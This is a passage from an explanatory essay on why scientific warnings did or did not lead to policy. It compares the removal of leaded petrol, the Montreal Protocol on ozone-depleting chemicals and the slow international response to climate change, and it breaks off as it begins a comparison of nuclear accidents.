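The average blood lead level in the mid-1970s was above 10 micrograms, the level American health authorities were using by the early 1990s to define lead poisoning in children, so the typical child of the 1970s had lead poisoning by that standard. Other sources of lead may account for part of the fall, but Kovarik notes that blood lead also dropped in many other countries when they removed lead from petrol.

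The record therefore supports a modest version of the claim that measurement and technology achieved what the accident could not. The converter started the process and weakened the opposition. Patterson's measurements and the early blood studies gave the EPA a health case for regulation. The later studies of children and the national population came too late to cause the first rule, but they made it much harder to reverse and helped justify stricter ones.

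### Lead paint and the rest of the world

Governments did act on lead paint, for which the evidence of harm was much older. A labour convention of 1921 restricted white lead in paint, mainly to protect painters, but the United States did not adopt it. *Round and Round It Goes* reports that by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had decided to ban or restrict lead paint. Edsall explained at the 1925 conference that painters worked separately and nobody could supervise them all, so governments increasingly concluded that the only way to control the danger was to remove the lead. He thought garages presented the same difficulty, but eight months later he signed the report that let leaded petrol return.

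These bans suggest that the American delay over paint was not due to a lack of science. They also make it harder to explain leaded petrol by American companies alone, because *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that virtually every country was using it by the 1970s and 1980s. Governments that had acted to protect painters from lead still allowed motorists to spread it in the streets. Painters were an identifiable group with a recognised disease, while most people harmed by exhaust fumes had no diagnosis.

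Countries could remove lead from petrol without a global treaty because, as with smoking, most of the health benefit goes to the country that acts. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching, and described the alternatives as commercially available and well understood. The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and 25 sub-Saharan African countries agreed on a plan to phase it out in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the Bayway poisonings.

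The American ban of 1996 covered only road vehicles, exempting aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. Lead from old exhaust fumes remains in city soils, where it can still reach children. Researchers now know of no safe level of exposure.

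## Why did damage to the ozone layer produce a working treaty?

Countries could remove lead from petrol one at a time because each kept most of the benefit. No country can protect the ozone above it alone, because ozone-depleting gases thin the layer worldwide wherever they are released. Yet states agreed to control these gases just thirteen years after the first scientific warning, before scientists had settled what was causing the worst of the damage.

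A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that came into use around 1930 as refrigerator coolants, replacing flammable or poisonous fluids. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, air conditioners and plastic foam, and as solvents.

### From theory to treaty

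In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

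*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after researchers linked ozone loss to skin cancer. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1977 Congress nevertheless let the EPA regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, which was nearly the opposite of the Kehoe rule for lead. The EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols in March 1978, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. People could easily picture skin cancer, and giving up aerosol sprays took little sacrifice.

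Most European governments preferred voluntary measures. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a CFC producer. Forecasts also became less alarming for a time. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 its forecast was 2 to 4%. In 1982 some American delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

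| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
| March 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols |
| 22 March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 16 September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| 15 March 1988 | An international panel attributes the hole mainly to CFCs and related chemicals |
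| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |

International efforts to protect the ozone layer began before the ozone hole was discovered, so the discovery only partly explains the treaty, though a popular account treats it as the cause. The United States had been asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols since 1983. The Vienna Convention, which came two months before the discovery, limited no chemicals, but the states that signed it agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol that might.

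The 1985 paper by Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the solar cycle was responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates therefore set the ozone hole aside and worked from forecasts of global ozone loss. Edward Parson's archival history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to a 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would lead to large ozone losses.

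Research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest. The scientists announced these results about two weeks after delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol.

The hole may still have helped. Sunstein quotes a study of British policy that found it "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations, and ministers had almost certainly seen the pictures. There would probably have been a treaty without it, though perhaps a weaker one. Attribution had a clearer effect on what came next. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after the panel's report, the company announced a complete phase-out. The business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (INSEAD, 2026) describes the announcement as the end of nearly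 two decades of evasion.

In comments reprinted in a blog post, *lost in ozone again* (2011), Parson rejects as "simply wrong" the common claim that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had profitable replacements for CFCs. European officials suspected this motive at the time, but Parson says the advances that showed the alternatives were viable came after governments had decided to halve CFC use.

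DuPont had studied some possible substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It stopped around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and no regulation seemed likely to make anyone buy them. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. The producers began their joint toxicity tests only after the treaty. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made partly from citrus fruit could replace CFCs in cleaning circuit boards, a use that many engineers had expected to be among the hardest to change.

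So DuPont had found promising molecules but had not yet turned them into products. This matters for policy because a government that waits for proven substitutes before regulating may remove the main reason to develop them.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept a treaty. It made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Sunstein suggests that American producers expected to do better than their foreign rivals in a market for new chemicals. If the United States was likely to tighten its own rules anyway, DuPont was better off with a treaty that bound European firms too. There were few producers to persuade (five in the United States), and the largest could hope to sell the replacements, unlike the Ethyl Corporation when regulators moved to restrict lead.

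### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level and, by 1998, to 50%. Each government could decide which uses to cut first. These cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but the parties could tighten them later. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental institute IGSD, calls this approach "start and strengthen".

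The treaty's rules made it fairly easy to strengthen. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list, they can make an "adjustment", by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and it binds every party without a new round of ratification. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1996.

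Expert panels gave the treaty's parties grounds for revising its controls. The treaty requires a review of the evidence at least every four years. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the available technology. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs sit on the technology panel's committees, and they could tell the parties which uses a factory could give up and how soon. If a company claimed it could not do without CFCs, an engineer from a competitor that had already stopped using them might therefore contradict it.

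The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from these countries, then stop exporting the chemicals to them, and later stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

The ten-state game from the theory of self-enforcing treaties shows how trade rules change a state's choice. Without them, a state loses 5 by joining, however many others have joined. Suppose the rules make an outsider lose 1 in trade for every member. With three members, a fourth state would lose 3 by staying out, which is less than the 5 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With six members, a seventh state would lose 6 by staying out, so it joins. The eighth would then lose 7 by staying out, so it joins too, and so do the last two.

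Trade restrictions of this kind can therefore bring in every state, but only after enough have joined for other reasons. So the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only when at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also easier to believe than a threat to resume pollution, because a member that shuts out foreign CFCs protects its own manufacturers from being undercut. DuPont had warned that without such restrictions, production might move to countries outside the treaty.

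Poorer countries objected for a different reason, because they had caused little of the damage and many of their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The 1987 text gave a ten-year delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, but China and India still refused to join. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. In the ten-state game, a payment of 6 would change a state's choice just as a penalty of 6 would. The fund still operates. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it carried over from earlier years.

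### What the United States stood to gain

Ronald Reagan's administration led the campaign for a strong treaty, although it generally opposed new regulation. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge it to take that role, but the White House budget office resisted. Sunstein reports that the argument was settled partly by a study from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Both the council and the EPA expected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 if ozone loss continued.

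Sunstein argues more broadly that America's own costs and benefits explain why it embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He compares the EPA's 1988 figures for ozone with climate figures from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries complying | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
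| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country had cut them. The prospect of free riding therefore could not have deterred it, although American cuts alone would have delayed much of the damage rather than prevented it. For this reason, Sunstein argues that the United States and other countries in its position did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Many of them cut their emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. For these countries, the treaty may partly have recorded what they already meant to do. This explanation is less plausible for China and India, which joined after the parties had offered funding.

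The figures are less precise than they look. The EPA's estimate of the ozone benefits depends on a fairly low discount rate, which counts deaths far in the future at close to their full value. Some studies by the Clinton administration put the cost of Kyoto much lower, though few officials believed them. Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objected that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems, and doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support the argument.

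National totals also leave out who pays. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, by a commentator on an earlier version of the article, makes this point. The long delay in removing lead from petrol supports it, since removal also offered the country a large net gain. A large national gain was probably necessary for American leadership on ozone, but it was enough only because the main producers could switch to other products.

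### Did it work?

The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The amount of these substances in the air high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

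The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and at its worst about 37 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The chemicals had changed little in a year, and the Ozone Secretariat attributes the larger hole mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps very cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in that air and speed up the destruction of ozone.

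The treaty exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use up as raw materials, known as feedstocks, because the negotiators assumed that very little would leak. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the leaks are larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

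The most serious known violation of the treaty came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, but the measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Differences between monitoring stations suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

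Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some operators. Two studies in 2021 found that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly back to their earlier level.

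The parties did not need to impose trade sanctions. China had accepted a legal duty to stop production and had taken money from the Multilateral Fund to do so, which made the evidence hard to dismiss. But the emissions did not appear in national reports. Independent scientists detected them because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, and could locate part of them only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Much of the global South has few stations. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more but could not agree on the arrangements. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions still exceed what countries report.

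Many of the substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, largely because of the treaty's success. On 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. Most industrial countries are to cut HFC use by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85% in the 2040s.

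The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It estimates that the amendment will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Restrictions on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment do not begin until 2033, so most states joined well before the restrictions could affect them, although they may have anticipated them.

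### How far the case can be generalised

The Kigali Amendment is the best evidence on this question because it extended the ozone treaty to HFCs, which damage the climate rather than the ozone layer. Governments still made faster progress on HFCs than on most other greenhouse gases, so the nature of the harm seems to matter less than the industry that causes it. A small number of chemical companies make HFCs, those companies can sell the replacements, and anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. Carbon dioxide is just as easy to measure, but it comes from nearly every part of the economy, and coal companies cannot expect to make money from whatever replaces coal.

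Other features of the treaty depend less on the industry. Where governments expect the evidence to improve, they can start with a modest limit and a simple way to tighten it. They can also ask engineers, rather than the regulated companies' lobbyists, what is feasible. Trade restrictions are harder to copy because they need a product that outsiders want to buy or sell, a way to recognise it at the border, and enough early members to make exclusion costly. The United States had reason to join the ozone treaty early even if no other country followed.

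## Why has measured warming not brought matching emission cuts?

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions threatens far larger industries than cutting CFCs did. Governments have responded to the evidence of warming, but slowly and unevenly, and some have since reversed some of their measures.

### Better evidence, higher emissions

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The central estimate is still about 3°C. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend, not chance variation. That same year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the research for them.

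| Year | State of the evidence | Fossil CO2 emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | The Charney panel estimates the warming from doubled CO2 | About 20 |
| 1990 | The IPCC expects a clear detection of the human effect to take a decade or more | About 23 |
| 2001 | The IPCC judges it likely that greenhouse gases caused most of the past 50 years' warming | About 26 |
| 2013 | The IPCC judges it extremely likely that people are the main cause | About 35 |
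| 2021 | The IPCC calls human influence on warming unequivocal | About 37 |
| 2026 | The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calls warming beyond 1.5°C unavoidable | 38.2 (projected) |

More than half of all the CO2 that people have ever released from fossil fuels dates from after the IPCC's first report.

Scientists have also learned to measure the human contribution to single weather events. They run climate models many times, with and without human emissions, and compare how often an event occurs. If a heatwave occurs in one of every 1,000 simulated years without the emissions and one of every 250 with them, the emissions made it four times as likely. In 2004 Peter Stott and colleagues used this method to show that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like the one that killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003. In 2021 researchers needed little more than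 a week to find that June's record heat in western Canada and the north-western United States would have been virtually impossible without climate change.

This kind of attribution may matter more in court than in elections, since extreme weather has had only weak effects on opinion. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) describes a US Supreme Court case on whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. Even if the communities win that point, they will have to connect their losses to particular companies.

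The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil CO2 emissions in 2026. The margin of error runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Part of the fall is due to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. But emissions from peat fires and damaged forests rose, so the project expects total CO2 emissions to reach 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. That would be the highest total of any year (Katz-Rosene, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, 2026).

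### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

Oil companies knew about the danger early. In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon memos showing that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared all the known projections that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed.

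Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections proved accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The researchers who assessed them also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 72%, while the forecasts that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right.

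ExxonMobil publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, according to *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the Potsdam Institute, where one of the study's researchers works. The company denies that it misled people. But in 1999 its chief executive dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation, when his own scientists' projections were tracking the temperature well.

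Exxon's projections are strong evidence of what the company knew, but weaker evidence of why emissions kept rising. Governments did not lack the information, since academic and government scientists were openly publishing forecasts of similar quality, and Exxon's researchers published some of theirs too. The public campaign probably did most harm in the United States, where doubt about the science became part of a party's identity. It can't account for much of the growth in emissions in China, whose government did not dispute the science and still built hundreds of coal plants.

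### Costs now, benefits later

A government that closes a coal plant imposes costs at once, but the climate benefit builds up over decades because CO2 stays in the air for centuries. The voters who pay get only a small part of that benefit, since most of it goes to people in other countries and many of the people who gain have not been born.

The present value of such distant benefits depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1.4% a year, roughly the rate in the British government's Stern Review of 2006, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $250 today. At 5%, it is worth less than $8. Two economists who agree on every scientific fact can therefore disagree about whether a large emission cut is worth making. More temperature measurements will not settle that disagreement, because the choice of rate depends partly on what people owe to later generations.

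Delayed benefits cannot explain all of the inaction, because large emitters have also passed up quicker gains at home, such as the cleaner air that Parry and colleagues estimated. In those cases, opposition from groups that would lose is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Assets that would lose their value

Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), identify those groups by what they own. Owners of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and coal plants, lose if governments cut emissions, while owners of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property, lose if governments do not. The article calls the politics existential because an oil field is worth nothing if nobody is allowed to use it, so its owners are fighting for the survival of their business.

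Under this theory, the balance of power can change, unlike in simpler accounts that blame powerful polluters. Warming threatens more coastal property each year, and each new wind farm gives another owner a stake in further emission cuts. As owners of vulnerable property become more worried and fossil fuel owners become poorer, a coalition for stronger policy could eventually win.

This theory may be too optimistic about the owners of threatened property. Most emissions come from outside the United States, so a homeowner in Miami cannot save the house by voting for an American carbon tax, but can press for a sea wall or subsidised insurance. Damage may therefore create demand for protection before it creates demand for emission cuts. The losses are also unequal. Gazmararian and Milner (2021) observe that the leading theories of climate politics, including this one, assume that warming damages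 everyone, whereas some cold regions may gain from it for a time.

Jessica Green, one of the theory's three originators, has since applied it to policy design. According to *Existential Politics*, a University of Toronto notice of her book, she argues that carbon pricing, net-zero targets and offsets all cater to the owners of fossil fuel assets. She would use tax, finance and trade rules to constrain those owners and create new owners of clean assets. Many economists would object that a high enough carbon price does constrain fossil fuel owners. She would have to make the political argument that those owners rarely let the price get that high.

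### Opponents in both parties

Changing the party in power does not necessarily remove opposition to climate policy. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Matto Mildenberger describes "double representation", in which heavy-industry firms have influence in conservative parties and unions in the same industries have influence in left-wing parties. Groups that would bear the costs of climate policy therefore help to write it whichever party governs.

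The American record up to about 2010 fits this well. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that limited emissions only in rich countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. To win votes, its drafters offered most of the early permits for free, many to electricity companies, but 44 Democrats still voted against it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

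Double representation tends to weaken a policy but does not always block it. Norway, which has both strong unions and a large oil industry, introduced a carbon tax in 1991 but exempted many of its factories or taxed them at a lower rate.

Climate votes in the United States have since become more partisan. No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the country's largest climate law. But the Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin, another senator from West Virginia, who favoured subsidies for clean energy over penalties for fossil fuels, and the law contained many subsidies but no general carbon price.

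### Laws that did not last

Industries that lose a vote on a climate law can try to weaken it later. Leah Stokes's *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) traces how American electricity companies and their allies did this to state clean energy laws. She suggests that opponents sometimes let a law through because nobody can yet foresee its effects, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Once the costs become clear, they fight the law in the legislature, before regulators and in the courts.

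Ohio passed a law in 2008 that required 12.5% of its electricity to come from renewable sources by 2025. Legislators froze the requirement in 2014. In 2019 they cut it to 8.5% and made customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two coal plants. FirstEnergy, whose former subsidiary owned the nuclear plants, later admitted to secretly paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House. The legislature then repealed the nuclear subsidies but did not restore the renewable target. National laws can be reversed too. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after a change of government.

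The Inflation Reduction Act tested whether new clean industries could protect the law that supported them. Most of the factory investment it attracted went to districts with Republican representatives, nearly all of whom voted in 2025 to end or shorten many of its tax credits. The factories' owners may have had too little time to gain political influence, but the result is evidence against the hope that subsidies quickly build enough political support to last.

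The largest reversal came on 12 February 2026, when the EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. The finding was the agency's formal ruling that greenhouse gases threaten health and so must be regulated. It followed a 2007 Supreme Court decision that these gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) puts the savings from the repeal at more than $1.3 trillion. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* (2026) notes that the rule covers only the finding for motor vehicles. In September, however, the agency also rolled back its standards for power plants.

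*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the economics institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the benefits lost by repealing the vehicle and power plant rules exceed the savings by more than $3.4 trillion. Part of that loss comes from dirtier air, so Americans will bear it whatever other countries do. As with leaded petrol, a large net gain to the country did not protect the rules.

The EPA based the repeal on its reading of the law and avoided arguing about climate science, according to *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026), by Jackson Walker, another law firm. The agency now holds that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles. Better evidence of harm would not answer that argument. A coalition including Massachusetts and California has asked a federal court to overturn the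 repeal, and Jones reports that the case was still pending on 19 November. If the courts uphold the EPA's reading, a later administration would probably need a new law from Congress to restore the standards.

### From Rio to Antalya

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The treaty aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* recounts. Industrial countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American emissions that year were roughly 15% above their 1990 level.

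The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrial countries. Together they were to cut their average emissions over 2008–2012 to about 5% below 1990 levels. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol formally met their targets, counting the emission credits that some of them bought. Emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had fallen below the target levels before the treaty existed, because heavy industry there collapsed after 1990. World emissions kept rising, largely because of countries that had no target. Kyoto had the binding limits that made the ozone treaty work, but it lacked trade restrictions against countries outside it and did not cover most of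 the growth in emissions.

Negotiators reversed this bargain in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Every country has to submit a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with a more ambitious one. Each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. In the last hours of the talks, American negotiators insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", so that rich countries would have no legal duty to meet economy-wide targets. A legal duty might have required Senate approval. Nearly every country joined the agreement, largely because it required so little of them.

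The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2025). It has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention, but it remains a party for now because the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026).

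The latest annual conference, COP31, was held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ran longer than any before it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main text, the "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Accounts differ over who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked language on fossil fuels and a majority that would not accept a text without it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, holds the EU responsible and says that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance.

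Both accounts describe a body that decides by consensus. The parties to the 1992 convention never adopted a voting rule, so a few governments can block a decision, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote. Governments that want to go further have begun to act outside the talks. About 80 of them signed a pledge in Antalya to aim for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035.

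### How much of a response has there been?

World greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's annual emissions-gap report. The report compares countries' pledges with a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| | Cut by 2030, from 2025 levels | Cut by 2035, from 2025 levels |
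|---|---|---|
| Needed for that path | 18% | 45% |
| Pledged, if countries carry out their plans in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

If countries keep their pledges, UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). That is 0.1°C more than it projected a year earlier, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement. Under current policies, it still expects 2.8°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

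Yet the outlook was worse during the Paris negotiations, when projections based on existing policies were typically around 3.5°C of warming or more. Growth in total CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade before last to 0.3% a year in the last decade, according to the Global Carbon Project. UNEP's summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

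Much of the improvement came from lower prices. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Germany paid for many of the early, expensive panels under a 2000 law that guaranteed its solar producers a high price for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers, with help from their government, expanded to supply that market, and panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Battery prices fell by a similar proportion as electric cars spread.

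German electricity customers paid for this through their bills, but every country could then buy the cheap panels. That is close to the catalytic process Hale described. Cheap panels also reduce the problem of delayed benefits, because a country can choose a solar farm over a coal plant on price alone, without considering the climate in 2100.

The Paris Agreement was only partly responsible. Germany's law was fifteen years older, and solar prices had already fallen steeply by 2015. The national plans may have persuaded investors that demand would last, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of lower prices.

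The response has failed by governments' own goals, since they have lost the chance to keep warming below 1.5°C. It has still been substantial, though slow and partial, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. The 0.7°C difference in projected warming is large, although some of it reflects earlier forecasts that overestimated the growth of fossil fuels. Coordination has been the weakest part of the response, and falling prices and a few governments' subsidies did much of what a common rule was supposed to do.

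Progress driven by low prices is harder to undo than a law. An American administration can cancel vehicle standards and obstruct wind farms, but it can't make Chinese solar panels expensive for Pakistan. However, low prices have not yet been enough. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, but fossil fuels still supply part of it, and India's emissions are on course to rise by 4.4% this year. Steelworks and airliners have no cheaper clean substitute yet, so governments will still have to impose costs to cut their emissions.

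## What separates the warnings that led to agreements from those that did not?

Ozone loss and climate change both cross borders, and scientists can measure both, but governments agreed on enforceable limits only for the chemicals that deplete ozone. The two problems differ in so many ways that comparing only these two cannot show which difference mattered. The Option Space looked at a wider set of crises and suggested five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: a permanent body already has the expertise and diplomatic standing to bring governments together, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a workable remedy is available.

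Nuclear power provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Three famous accidents involved broadly the same technology and the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but had very different results.

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up. The Kemeny Commission's report led the federal nuclear regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning.

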